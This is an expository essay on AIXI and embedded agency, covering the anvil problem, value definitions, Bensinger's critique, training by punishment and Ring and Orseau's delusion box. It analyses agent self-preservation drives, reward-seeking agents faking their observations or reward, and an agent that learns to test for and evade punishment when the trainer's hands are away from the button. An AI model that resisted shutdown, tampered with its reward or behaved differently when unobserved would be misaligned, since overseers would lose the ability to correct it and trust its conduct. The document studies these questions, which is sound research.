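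In other risky environments, an agent can have a nonzero chance of living forever. Suppose the risk of death is 1/4 in the first cycle, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. Then half of all agents never die, and the theorem applies to them. But the true risk also shrinks to 0, so their estimate ends up correct. More generally, leaving aside histories with a total probability of 0, an agent lives forever only if the risks it meets have a finite sum, which means they must shrink to 0.

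The surprising part of the result is therefore that almost all agents that survive long enough in the lamp box estimate their risk of death at close to 0, though each still has a 10% chance of dying in the next cycle. Martin and colleagues show that when the safe twin generates the percepts, the expected squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the twin's add up to a finite number over all cycles. Agents that have survived so far in the lamp box have seen exactly the kind of history that the twin would generate, with the lamp lit about two-thirds of the time, so their estimates approach the twin's.

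### The cliff

AIXI can become confident that it will survive without concluding that nothing could kill it. As Martin and colleagues put it, "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." In their example, one action is perfectly safe and always produces the same percept, while the other is a jump off a cliff, after which no percept ever arrives. AIXI takes the safe action in every cycle. The hypotheses that the jump is deadly and that it is harmless make the same predictions about the safe action, so AIXI's experience never changes their relative probability. However long AIXI lives, it still believes that the jump might kill it.

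AIXI keeps the fear here because it never faces the danger. In the lamp box, it loses the fear because it faces the danger in every cycle and survives.

A hammer that AIXI has never used is like the cliff. If the programs in which the hammer ends AIXI's percepts start with 1/257 of the weight, they still have 1/257 after a million presses of the safe button L, unless AIXI gets other evidence about hammers. That is enough to deter AIXI from accepting an extra 0.01 of reward. A starting weight of 1/513 would also stay the same, but it would be too small to deter AIXI.

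Martin and colleagues state that AIXI will never take the deadly action in their example, jumping off a cliff, but Theorem 7 guarantees this only for AIμ. AIXI avoids jumping if it gives enough weight to the programs in which the jump is deadly, and that weight has to come from the universal prior before AIXI has any experience of jumping. If the prior instead favours programs in which jumping brings a large reward, AIXI jumps.

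### Two definitions of value

In all of these calculations, the agent keeps the credit for rewards it received before the percepts stopped. An older definition of AIXI's value takes that credit away. Leike and Hutter compare the two definitions, which they call recursive and iterative. If γ_*k* is the weight that the discount gives to cycle *k*, and ν(*e*_*t* … *e*_*k*) is the probability of a run of percepts, given the history so far and the agent's actions, then the two values are, up to a common scaling factor,

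$$V^{\text{rec}} = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\ \sum_{e_t \ldots e_k} \gamma_k r_k\ \nu(e_t \ldots e_k)$$

$$V^{\text{it}} = \lim_{m\to\infty}\ \sum_{e_t \ldots e_m} \big(\gamma_t r_t + \cdots + \gamma_m r_m\big)\ \nu(e_t \ldots e_m)$$

The recursive formula multiplies each reward by the probability that the environment lasts long enough to deliver it. The iterative formula multiplies the whole series of rewards by the probability that the environment lasts to cycle *m*, then takes the limit as *m* goes to infinity. The two values are equal if the environment never ends, but if it can end, the iterative value includes only the futures that go on forever.

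Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward, say 0.001, and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent that uses the recursive value chooses the first action. An agent that uses the iterative value chooses the second, because the iterative value leaves out rewards received before the environment ends. Leike and Hutter conclude that the iterative agent does not maximise expected reward.

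They describe the iterative value as one that "conditions on surviving forever", but the formula doesn't divide by the probability of surviving, as it would have to if the agent took its survival for granted. This makes the agent more careful, because by dying it loses the rewards it would have collected before death as well as those still to come.

In the hammer example, let *p* again be the probability that the usual rewards continue after the blow, and suppose the percepts stop otherwise. Under the recursive value, the agent accepts a chance of death of up to 1 in 450, as before. Under the iterative value, the 0.51 counts only if the percepts continue, so smashing is worth 5.01*p* and the agent accepts a chance of death of at most 1 in 501.

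If the agent cannot avoid the danger, the iterative value no longer distinguishes between policies. In the lamp box, where the risk is 10% in every cycle, the probability of lasting to cycle *m* goes to 0 as *m* grows, so every policy has an iterative value of 0. An agent that could earn either 1 or nothing in each cycle would have no reason to prefer the 1. Under the recursive value, earning 1 per cycle is worth about 4.7 and earning nothing is worth 0.

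Hutter's one-line equation has the iterative form, with a fixed last cycle *m* in place of the limit. Its last sum includes only programs that print percepts through cycle *m*, so if a program gives a reward of 0.51 and then stops before *m*, that reward is not counted. Martin and colleagues use the recursive value, and Theorem 5 depends on it. Adding a permanent state of reward 0 to Leike and Hutter's example would raise the iterative value of the first action from 0 to 1, because the future after that action would no longer end.

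Leike and Hutter preferred the recursive definition mainly for its computability. They hold that an ideal agent should be limit-computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer could approach it. For an infinite horizon, recursive AIXI meets this standard if its actions may fall short of the best by a small margin. Iterative AIXI fails it for some choices of universal Turing machine, even with that margin. They leave open whether it is reasonable to think the environment might end.

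### Ignorance instead of death

A program that stops printing may simply have run out of predictions. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about the next percept, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of death. *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth's short introduction to their paper, calls the death interpretation not "sufficiently justified" and describes the paper as early work without complete proofs.

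The loss can easily fail to track the destruction of the machine. A short program might print exactly 1,000 percepts and halt because a counter has run out, which adds to the loss in cycle 1,001 even if nothing in the room breaks. The program that reads its percepts from a simulated camera keeps printing after the simulated hammer has crushed the processor, so it adds nothing to the loss. The theorems about death apply to hardware only to the extent that the end of the percepts coincides with the end of the machine.

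If the missing probability represents ignorance, a semimeasure stands for a set of ordinary probability distributions, called a credal set. The set includes every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In the lamp example, where 0.1 is missing, the probability of a lit lamp could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7.

An agent with a set of distributions needs an additional rule for making decisions. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule based on a generalised average called the Choquet integral. For each policy, the agent computes the lowest expected total reward under any distribution in the set, then picks the policy with the highest minimum. They prove that if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, this minimum equals the recursive value, because the worst that could follow an interrupted history is a reward of 0 forever, which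 gives the same total as death. So on the usual reward scale, a pessimistic agent with no concept of death behaves exactly like one that treats every loss of probability as death.

On other reward scales they can disagree. In Wyeth and Hutter's example with two actions, the possible rewards are 1 and 2. The worst case after an interruption is a reward of 1 forever, which raises the value of always taking the dangerous action from 2/3 to 4/3. The safe action is still worth 1, so the pessimistic agent takes the dangerous one.

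Suppose AIXI assigns a probability of 0.9 to programs in which the usual rewards continue after the hammer blow, and 0.1 to programs that stop after giving the reward for the blow. The table shows the value of smashing the hardware on the original reward scale and on the one shifted down by 1. Leaving the hammer alone has a value of 5.0 on the original scale and −5.0 on the shifted one.

| How the agent treats the missing 0.1 | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
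|---|---|---|
| Death, recursive value | 4.56, keeps hardware | −4.54, smashes it |
| Death, iterative value | 4.51, keeps hardware | −4.49, smashes it |
| Ignorance, worst case | 4.56, keeps hardware | −5.44, keeps it |
| Ignorance, normalised | 5.01, smashes hardware | −4.99, smashes it |

Agents that treat the loss as death choose differently when the reward scale shifts, because the reward for death stays at 0 while all other rewards move. Agents that treat the loss as ignorance make the same choice on both scales, because the pessimist fills the gap with the lowest possible reward, which moves with the scale, and normalisation removes the gap. The switch from self-preservation to suicide in Theorems 7 and 8 therefore comes from counting only the rewards received before a history is interrupted.

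Pessimism also has the technical advantage that, for suitable utility functions, a program can approximate the worst-case value from below. The value based on death can lose this property if rewards can be negative. But pessimism gives the designer less freedom, because it sets the value of an interrupted history to that of its worst continuation and so cannot reproduce every utility a designer might assign to dying.

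Wyeth and Hutter do not think that ignorance alone justifies pessimism, and they suggest looking for a well-founded form of normalisation instead. After normalisation, a program that stops at the hammer blow no longer counts against pressing the button, however much weight it had. Only programs that keep printing percepts but predict lower rewards after the blow could still make AIXI protect its hardware.

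## Could AIXI learn that its hardware matters?

Only programs that predict low rewards, or no percepts at all, after the blow can make AIXI cautious about the hammer. Experience changes the weights of programs, so a suitable education might give these programs enough weight to do so. Rob Bensinger argued in 2014 that it would not. His essay *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Rob, who represents Bensinger's and Yudkowsky's views, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI whose views may differ from Hutter's. Anonymous comments sent to Bensinger by three AIXI researchers, and later work by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, answer some of Rob's points but not others.

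### Why the shortest program goes on

Rob's main argument is that a program that prints AIXI's whole history and then halts is longer than it needs to be. The instruction to halt takes up bits, and nothing in the history requires it. A program without that instruction is shorter, fits the history equally well, and goes on printing percepts.

Xia tries to make death easier to express by letting programs print a third symbol, 2, alongside 0 and 1. Rob answers that adding the symbol changes nothing, because a program can print a 2 and then return to 0s and 1s. Xia therefore deletes every program that prints anything other than 2 after its first 2. But a program that prints the history followed by endless 2s is still longer than one that prints the history and continues the same pattern.

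Xia observes that some sequences make their own end predictable. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor gives a high weight to 2 followed by 0s forever. Rob accepts the example but denies that an agent's life looks like this. By the time AIXI reaches a cliff, its history is full of ups and downs, in which every run of 0s has given way to a 1 and every punishment has ended. The simplest program that reproduces this history is unlikely to predict 0s forever after a jump. Rob compares AIXI to someone who keeps getting cut and burned while making toast, and who has no reason to conclude that the universe will end at the next attempt.

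However, programs can stop printing without a halting instruction, because AIXI's mixture also contains programs that loop forever without output. One of the anonymous specialists puts the prior probability of dying at cycle *t* at about 2^−K(*t*), where K(*t*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number *t*. A round number like 1,000,000 has a short program, while a typical seven-digit number needs about 23 bits, which gives it a probability of roughly one in eight million. The specialist thinks the right experience could bring AIXI's estimate of the probability of death arbitrarily close to 1, but calls for a formal proof or disproof. The formula by itself gives AIXI no reason to avoid anvils, because the probability it assigns to death depends only on the cycle number.

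Rob shows that the fatal program is longer, but he also needs to show by how much. He says that AIXI will never strongly expect death, but in the earlier hammer example, a chance of about 1 in 450 of losing its later rewards was enough to make AIXI refuse an extra 0.01. The small-gain argument therefore requires the fatal program to be at least nine bits longer.

### Death as a dark screen

Another specialist argues that death doesn't have to be an ending, because there is no real difference between receiving no more percepts and receiving the observation "black" forever with a fixed low reward. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment in which the observation stays black in this way. If the fixed reward is 0, both kinds of death have the same value under the theorem of Martin and colleagues.

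The dark screen also has an advantage for learning, because AIXI can observe it and survive to update on it. A reader's comment under *The Problem with AIXI* describes an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. Suppose there are ten machines and each adds 0.05 to the reward, for a total of 0.5 per cycle. If one machine burns down, its part of the observation goes blank permanently and the reward falls to 0.45. A second fire lowers the reward to 0.40.

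A short program now fits the history. In this program, each working machine adds 0.05 to the reward and a broken one shows nothing. The same program predicts a blank observation and a reward of 0 once the last machine burns, although AIXI has never experienced that. A program that makes an exception for the last machine is longer, so AIXI's preference for simplicity makes it more cautious here. With a discount factor of 0.9, the last machine's future rewards are worth 0.45, so AIXI would not burn it for an extra 0.01.

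Another reader objected that this AIXI would treat the machine in New York as a helpful building, without recognising it as part of itself. AIXI would protect the building either way, so its decision is the same. A more serious limit of the example is that each fire destroys a camera, a set of motors and a processor together, so AIXI cannot learn from the fires which of the three it depends on.

### Where actions enter the world

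Suppose a short program P simulates the entire physical universe, including the robot. AIXI's hypotheses must take in actions and output percepts, so P needs two additions before AIXI can use it as a hypothesis. Injection code overrides the simulated physics at the robot's output port and puts AIXI's action there. Extraction code reads the next percept from the robot's input port. E is P with both additions.

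E's predictions after an accident depend on the two ports. The extraction code might read the electric field at the points in space where the input memory normally sits. Those points still have a field after the hammer scatters the memory, so E keeps printing percepts, though they may be strange. If the hammer misses both ports and crushes only the processor, E behaves like the earlier simulation of the room, and an AIXI that relies on E expects to survive the loss of its processor.

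Defenders of AIXI reply that the processor really does produce the actions. For a computable approximation of AIXI, a program might leave out the injection code and let the simulated processor choose the actions. No program can do this for exact AIXI, because none can compute its choices. The program for the approximation, N, could be shorter than E, and it describes the robot correctly.

Yet N cannot affect what AIXI does. It ignores the action it receives, so it predicts the same rewards whichever action AIXI considers. Suppose N has 99% of the weight and predicts rewards worth 5.0. E has the remaining 1%, and under E keeping the hardware is worth 5.0 and smashing it 5.01. Then keeping the hardware has a total value of 5.0, and smashing it has a value of

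$$0.99 \times 5.0 + 0.01 \times 5.01 = 5.0001$$

AIXI smashes the processor. N adds the same amount to both options, so E decides the matter with a hundredth of the weight.

AIXI will protect its processor only if it predicts with a program that uses its actions and makes their effect depend on the processor. One such program, F, adds a condition to E, injecting AIXI's action only while the simulated processor works. In F, the simulated robot stands still after the blow whatever AIXI chooses, and the rewards stop. Defenders expect a good physicist to favour something like F, since a robot that keeps moving without a working processor would break the laws AIXI has learned.

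Xia suggests that AIXI could learn from a dead motor that its actions need a working body. Rob doubts this. He replies that AIXI might expect to act by some new route after losing its body entirely, perhaps by lifting heavy objects telepathically. He doesn't claim to know what AIXI would expect, but he thinks that if it has always lived in a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory.

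E and F make the same predictions as long as the processor works. So, as with the untried cliff, ordinary experience never changes their relative weight, no matter how much physics AIXI learns. AIXI would have to see its processor fail and recover before it could learn which program predicts better.

Learning more about the computer's internal parts may even make AIXI less careful. An AIXI that knows its computer only as a closed box, which needs power and emits actions, has reason to protect the whole box. Once it has a detailed model of the inside, the injection code in E makes the transistors behind the output port irrelevant to the actions. They draw power, give off heat and appear to do nothing, so AIXI would have a reason to remove them while leaving the ports intact.

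Rob proposes that an agent should have "bridge hypotheses", which are revisable beliefs about how its experiences correspond to physical states. He thinks AIXI has only one rigid rule, that its percepts are whatever the true program prints. But extraction code partly serves the same purpose, since AIXI weighs competing programs that read their percepts from different places. AIXI has no equivalent for its actions, because every program receives them from outside. Rob admits that his alternative is informal, and Xia points out that nobody has shown it would work better.

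### Watching its own body and other machines

Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice, according to a reader who discussed it with him and reported the conversation under *The Problem with AIXI*. Hutter reportedly thinks a robot running AIXI would learn about its hardware by watching its own actions through its camera, much as a person writing on paper sees the hand holding the pen. One specialist likewise expects an embodied AIXI to model its body well enough to consider modifying it. But in Hutter's reported view, the robot might not learn about the part that generates and stores its actions, which is important because that is the part the anvil would destroy.

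Xia wants to close this gap with a sensor that scans AIXItl's transistors and reports the state of each one. Rob replies that AIXItl might predict every reading and still plan as though its memory could never be damaged. The sensor adds percepts, but the planning rule is still based on the assumption that AIXItl will choose its later actions using an intact history.

Rob argues that watching others die would not teach AIXI that its hardware matters either. A person who sees people die, or change after a brain injury, draws conclusions about a class of minds that includes their own. AIXI can't do this because it is not computable, so it isn't among its own hypotheses. AIXItl can't either, because it is too long to be among the programs it considers. An AIXI that saw its twin die would treat the death as just another series of percepts. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob concludes that even two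 physically identical AIXIs could never fully understand each other, and that neither could apply what it learned about the other to itself.

Xia answers that a small program can contain generalisations about a larger one, as a brain can think about a galaxy. A reader of the essay suggested a related experiment in which several AIXItl machines get cameras, mirrors and a cable for reading each other's percepts. Somebody then drops an anvil on one machine, and the others read garbage from it. Another reader objected that the surviving machines still receive percepts of their own, so none of them has experienced death.

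The objection works if death must end all percepts. If death can instead produce garbage percepts with a low reward, the survivors have seen the event they need to predict. A program whose rule is that a crushed machine's line carries garbage needs no extra bits to cover the survivor's own line, but it would need extra bits to exempt that line. AIXI cannot represent itself as one of the machines, but it can represent its percept line as one of the lines, which may be enough for this decision. Rob is therefore wrong that AIXI cannot draw this inference. Whether it does depends on whether the shortest program that fits its history treats all the lines alike.

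Xia also argues that if a more realistic reasoner predicts better than AIXI, then AIXI already contains a program that simulates this reasoner and will come to rely on it. Rob replies that this program has to predict percepts better than every rival. A simpler rival can match the realistic reasoner's predictions so far and differ only in what it predicts after the anvil falls. E and F are such a pair, so AIXI has no reason to rely on the better program until it has experience that distinguishes them.

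In the discussion under his essay, Bensinger acknowledged that if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one, his criticism is very wrong.

### Training by punishment

Perhaps a trainer could make AIXI behave safely without giving it accurate beliefs. Xia proposes that a human lower AIXI's reward a little whenever it starts to lift an anvil, and raise it when AIXI moves away from a volcano. AIXI then doesn't need to understand death, as long as it predicts a low reward for whatever would kill it.

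This works best for dangers that AIXI can avoid. A robot that does cancer research can stay away from cliffs, but one that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement is fatal and a gradual punishment gives it little guidance. Rob then raises three objections about what the punishment teaches, how large it is and when it stops.

AIXI learns to predict when the trainer will punish it. If a danger is so unusual that the trainer would overlook it, AIXI expects no punishment and has no reason to keep away. Xia objects that AIXI is extremely good at generalising, so after being hurt as it approached eight deadly things, it will recognise a ninth. But those eight lessons fit two rules, that deadly things bring punishment and that things the trainer considers deadly bring punishment. The second rule is the true one, and a better predictor will find it sooner, so AIXI's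 skill at generalising doesn't make Xia's plan work in this case.

The size of the punishment matters because the trainer can demonstrate only brief ones. Suppose the usual reward is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and AIXI has learned that going over the edge costs it one cycle at a reward of 0. It also gives a probability *q* to a reward of 1 in every later cycle at the bottom. If it otherwise expects its usual rewards to resume, jumping is worth

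$$9q + 4.5\,(1-q)$$

which exceeds the 5.0 from staying put once *q* is above 1/9. If AIXI had learned to expect a reward of 0 forever, *q* would have to be above 5/9. To hold AIXI back as firmly as a correct fear of death would, the trainer has to make it expect a much larger punishment than any it has received.

Xia suggests punishments that grow without limit towards the edge. Rob answers that unlimited punishments would expose AIXI to Pascal's mugging, in which a far-fetched hypothesis determines a decision because its stakes are so enormous. They settle on a very large but finite punishment, though Rob warns that avoiding it might then dominate everything else AIXI does.

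Finally, AIXI may notice that punishment comes only when the trainer's hands are near the button. It then has a reason to test whether it is still punished at the edge when the hands are gone. Suppose a path along the edge would raise its reward from 0.5 to 0.6 in every cycle, a gain worth 1.0 in total. If AIXI is punished, it gets 0 for one cycle, a loss of 0.5, and returns to the safe path. The test is worthwhile if AIXI assigns a probability of more than one third to escaping punishment. If it expects punishment to last five cycles, the loss rises to about 2.05 and the required probability to about two thirds. A stricter trainer can therefore delay the test, but after a successful test AIXI will stop avoiding the edge when the trainer's hands are away from the button.

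One specialist compares the task to raising a child. Adults punish dangerous experiments, sometimes deceive the child, and later teach the child to do some dangerous things safely. The specialist sees it as a blessing that AIXI is not guaranteed to eventually act almost optimally in every environment. AIXI can permanently hold false beliefs if they fit everything it observes and it never acts in a way that would disprove them. It also explores only as much as its expected reward justifies. A trainer can therefore preserve a false fear indefinitely by ensuring that AIXI always expects to lose too much reward by testing it, though the specialist concedes that this might be very hard over long periods.

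A sensor could automatically lower the reward whenever the body is damaged, so AIXI would not see a person delivering the penalty. Wyeth recommends a signal like this for the early stages, while AIXI still knows little about its surroundings. But he thinks the usual version of AIXI would probably destroy itself eventually if it became powerful enough to plan around the signal.

Xia's most elaborate idea is to start AIXI in a simulated hell before giving it a body, so that it suspects it will return there if it loses the body. Rob objects that if AIXI can test this belief, it will find out that the engineers staged the experience, and that if it is too afraid of hell to test the belief, the fear may spread to harmless actions. This could happen because nobody knows what else the simplest program containing both ordinary physics and hell would predict.

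### Which actions count as AIXI's own

Xia has another plan that doesn't rely on deception. Engineers could make small, reversible changes to the hardware, for example by holding a magnet to a fuse so that AIXI's right arm slows down. AIXI would learn how its body works from a long series of such experiments.

Changes to AIXI's arms cause no difficulty in principle. One specialist imagines that from cycle 718 onwards, the right arm moves when AIXI chooses to move the left. This is just another computable environment, so AIXI can learn it. AIXI can also learn any computable change to its sensors, though no agent could handle changes that no program can compute.

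An electrode inside the chip is different, because it can alter the choice before the robot carries it out. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could learn from such interference. According to Wyeth, they eventually noticed they were using different definitions of how AIXI behaves after an action it would not have chosen. AIXI's equation determines what it does only on histories that its own policy can produce. The definition needs an extension to cover off-policy histories, which contain other actions.

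In the usual extension, AIXI takes the actions in its history as given and chooses the best action from that point on. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The friend's mistakes reveal nothing about the game's rules. Similarly, AIXI's programs take actions as input and do not predict them, so a strange action is not evidence for or against any program.

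Suppose L normally moves the robot's left arm and R its right arm. The camera shows the arms and a lamp that lights up when current flows through the electrode. In the third cycle, the current changes AIXI's choice.

| Cycle | Electrode lamp | AIXI's choice | Action carried out | Arm that moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | L | L | left |
| 2 | off | R | R | right |
| 3 | on | L | R | right |

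The usual AIXI remembers the actions the robot carried out: L, R, R. The rule that L moves the left arm and R the right arm fits all three cycles, and the electrode seems to have no effect. Engineers could steer AIXI this way for days without giving it any evidence that its choices depend on the chip.

Wyeth's redefined AIXI ignores the recorded actions and works out what it would have chosen. Let π be AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, so that it gives exactly one action for each history. The agent takes the percepts *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on from its memory and calculates

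$$a_1^* = \pi(\text{empty history}), \qquad a_2^* = \pi(a_1^* e_1), \qquad a_3^* = \pi(a_1^* e_1 a_2^* e_2)$$

and so on up to the present. It then chooses its next action as AIXI would after this recalculated history. In the table, the recalculated actions are L, R, L. The simple rule predicted that the left arm would move in the third cycle, so the agent discards it. The remaining programs include those in which current in the electrode changes which arm moves.

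Let μ be the true environment, let *f* be the rule by which interference turns chosen actions into actual ones, and let μ_*f* be an environment with that interference built in. Wyeth proves that the redefined agent, acting in μ with interference, is as likely to receive any given series of percepts as ordinary AIXI is when acting in μ_*f* with no further interference.

For example, suppose that in one cycle the agent chooses L, the electrode changes L to R with probability 0.3, and a second lamp lights with probability 0.6 after L and 0.2 after R. The lamp lights with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, whether one treats the electrode as part of the agent or part of the environment. The recalculated choices are the same in both cases, so the probabilities also match in later cycles. The two agents therefore have the same expected reward, and if the interference is computable, μ_*f*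 is one of the environments that AIXI can consider.

The step from electrodes to anvils is an informal argument. Wyeth assumes that engineers let the agent study the outside world and also interfere with its chip without destroying it. The interference follows the laws of physics, so a program that already contains those laws needs few extra bits to describe how the chip affects actions. Program F gains weight over E because E cannot account for the arm moving the wrong way. F also predicts that crushing the chip will permanently stop the agent's choices from affecting the world, possibly with a reward of 0 forever, so an agent that gives F most of the weight refuses to drop the anvil. The agent has learned only that its choices have no effect without the chip, and still doesn't represent the chip as their source.

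Wyeth argues that, as long as the chip works properly, this agent should favor programs that use its recalculated choices over programs like N, in which the chip's physics determines everything and the agent's choices have no effect. The argument is that physics predicts those choices only with uncertainty, because AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class, while the recalculated choices are exact, so programs that use them predict the percepts better.

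The redefinition repairs the agent's record of its actions but leaves its record of percepts unprotected. Rob warns that AIXI won't learn much from tampering with its memory if the tampering makes AIXI forget that it happened, and the recalculation relies on those memories. A real machine would also have to approximate AIXI. After an upgrade, it might recalculate its earlier choices, find better ones, and mistake its earlier lack of computing power for outside interference. Wyeth suspects that under some methods of approximation this would lead the machine to seek more computing power, but has not been able to prove it.

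### Letting AIXI predict its own actions

One could also make the agent's hypotheses predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It uses a universal mixture over whole sequences of alternating actions and percepts, so the same program can account for both. This is the most direct way to turn AIXI into an embedded agent, and Wyeth and Hutter note that researchers usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

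Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on a very simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the percept is a reward equal to the action. Ordinary AIXI handles this easily. A program that copies the action has a fixed starting weight in AIXI's mixture and never makes a mistake, so the probability that the mixture gives to the correct percepts never falls below that weight, however long the run. They prove that for joint AIXI there is an infinite sequence of actions along which the corresponding probability falls to 0.

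This is because programs in joint AIXI's mixture can gain weight by predicting actions. Suppose two programs have equal weight. Program C gives each action a probability of one half and then copies the action as the percept. Program D is certain that the next action will be 1, and then stops without predicting a percept. If the action is 1, C's weight halves while D's stays the same, so D has two thirds of the total. The mixture then gives the correct percept a probability of only 1/3, although C has never been wrong about a percept. The next percept eliminates D, but a suitable series of actions can keep raising the share of weight held by other programs like it.

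In this example, Solomonoff normalisation would raise the 1/3 to 1, because no program predicts a wrong percept. More generally, Wyeth and Hutter prove that with normalisation the joint mixture learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts continue. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open. The two theorems imply that the failure in the copying environment is, in the long run, due to missing probability rather than confidence in wrong percepts. If missing probability is read as the chance of death, joint AIXI keeps expecting to die in a perfectly safe box, which is the opposite of the mistake in the anvil problem.

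The theorem assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and the damaging series of actions cannot be computable. Joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce such a series. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes joint AIXI as an illustration of what goes wrong with this approach, not as a proposed solution. It adds that joint AIXI's policy is probably too hard to compute to belong to the class of sequences that the agent considers. If so, the true history may not be among the agent's hypotheses.

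Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, a version developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its programs can consult an oracle that answers questions about programs with access to the same oracle. This puts the agent at the same level of computability as its environments, so it has no reason to treat its own actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

### What a theorem about the hammer would need

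None of these results proves that ordinary AIXI destroys its hardware. When Wyeth and Hutter released their 2025 paper, Wyeth wrote that he had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and had not found one. He has also pointed out that AIXI wouldn't necessarily destroy itself just because nothing guarantees that it would learn to protect itself.

No theorem can show that every version of AIXI would learn that its hardware matters, or that none would, because the universal prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Suppose AIXI has always received a reward of 0.5 and must now make a one-off choice between carrying on and smashing its hardware for a reward of 0.51. Its history fits both a deterministic environment in which the usual rewards continue after it smashes the hardware and one in which every later reward is 0.

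A designer can build a machine that runs the first environment unless its program begins with twenty 1s. In that case, the machine removes those digits and runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would. The machine is still universal, since it can run any program that has twenty 1s added to the front. But the first environment now has all but about a millionth of the weight, so AIXI smashes its hardware. If the designer builds in the second environment instead, an AIXI with exactly the same history leaves its hardware alone.

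Both machines are contrived, and a defender or a critic of AIXI could reasonably exclude them. But to prove anything about the hammer, either would have to specify which universal machines they allow and what the agent has already seen happen to its own chip.

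## What changes when the agent's own code is part of its environment?

AIXI's equation assumes that the same calculation will choose every later action. Several researchers have dropped this assumption by placing the agent's code, the program that computes its policy, inside the environment, where other programs can read it and accidents can damage it. Such an agent can lose its ability to act well, and whether it protects that ability depends on how its equation values the actions of a damaged successor.

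### What a chess robot has to know

The best-known argument that an agent will protect itself comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to keep themselves from harm. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) illustrated the claim with a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive.

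The robot has this reason to guard its plug only if it predicts that it will win no chess games while it is off. In the hammer example, *p* was the agent's prediction about whether the hammer would end its rewards. AIμ behaves as Omohundro expects because it knows that the hammer will end them. An AIXI with *p* above 0.998 does not behave that way, although it also pursues only reward.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) denies that Omohundro's argument applies to existing programs. It points out that people define the space a chess program searches, which is the game of chess. On this view, the designers have goals but the program does not. An ordinary chess program does search only board positions, none of which contains a plug. AIXI's equation, by contrast, covers every computable environment, including ones with plugs and people who pull them,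 but it omits the machine that will choose AIXI's later actions.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied what happens when an agent like AIXI can lose its code. They began with a simpler case, in which the agent can alter its own percepts.

They place a device called a delusion box between the world and the agent's inputs. Part of each action is a small program, which the box applies to every observation before passing it on. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that always reports a reward of 1. The box stands for any such shortcut, including reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

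Ring and Orseau compare four agents, which differ in what they maximise and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Total reward up to a horizon | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as early as possible | Fakes the observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Number of correct predictions | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
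| Knowledge-seeking | Number of hypotheses ruled out by its horizon, weighted by prior probability | Mostly leaves it alone |

The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability that it does, and let *r̄* be the expected reward per cycle without using it. Using the box is worth at least *P* per cycle. Ignoring it is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn the full reward in every world without a box. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, once

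$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an expected reward of 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence. Its utility halves with every cycle of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten cycles in the world but only four with fake observations, the agent prefers the fake observations once *P* exceeds 2^(4−10), or 1/64.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from writing its own observations, because they cannot rule out hypotheses about the world outside the delusion box. Ring and Orseau therefore consider it the most suitable design for a general AI.

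### When the agent can lose its code

So far the agents have nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau next put their code in the environment. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action together with the code it would like to run next, and the environment returns the code that will actually run. The value of an action *a* after a history *h* becomes

$$v(ha) = \sum_{o,\,c} \rho(o, c \mid ha)\,\big[\,w\,u(h') + v\big(h'\,c(h')\big)\,\big]$$

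ρ represents the agent's beliefs, *o* is the next observation and *c* is the code that the environment returns. The history *h*′ is *h* with the new action, observation and code added, *u* is the utility of *h*′, and *w* is the weight of that cycle. The last term contains *c*(*h*′), the action that the returned code outputs.

AIXI's equation takes a maximum over future actions, so it values the future as if the best available action will follow. Ring and Orseau's equation instead uses whatever action the remaining code would choose. Suppose the hammer button gives a reward of 0.51 and replaces the agent's code with a program that gets no reward. Under Ring and Orseau's equation, pressing the button is worth only 0.51, so an agent that expects 5.0 from not pressing it will refuse.

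Ring and Orseau introduce a survival agent to find out how much their agents value their own code. The survival agent's utility is 1 in each cycle when its original code is intact, and 0 otherwise. They argue that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like the survival agent.

The argument uses a special case in which the agent's code can change only into a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box report a reward of 0. The optimal agent keeps its reward at 1 while its original code is running, so its reward is 1 exactly when that code is intact. The same is true of the survival agent's utility. Since both agents also have the same horizon, they make the same choices. The box alters only the reward, so the agent can still watch the world for threats to its code.

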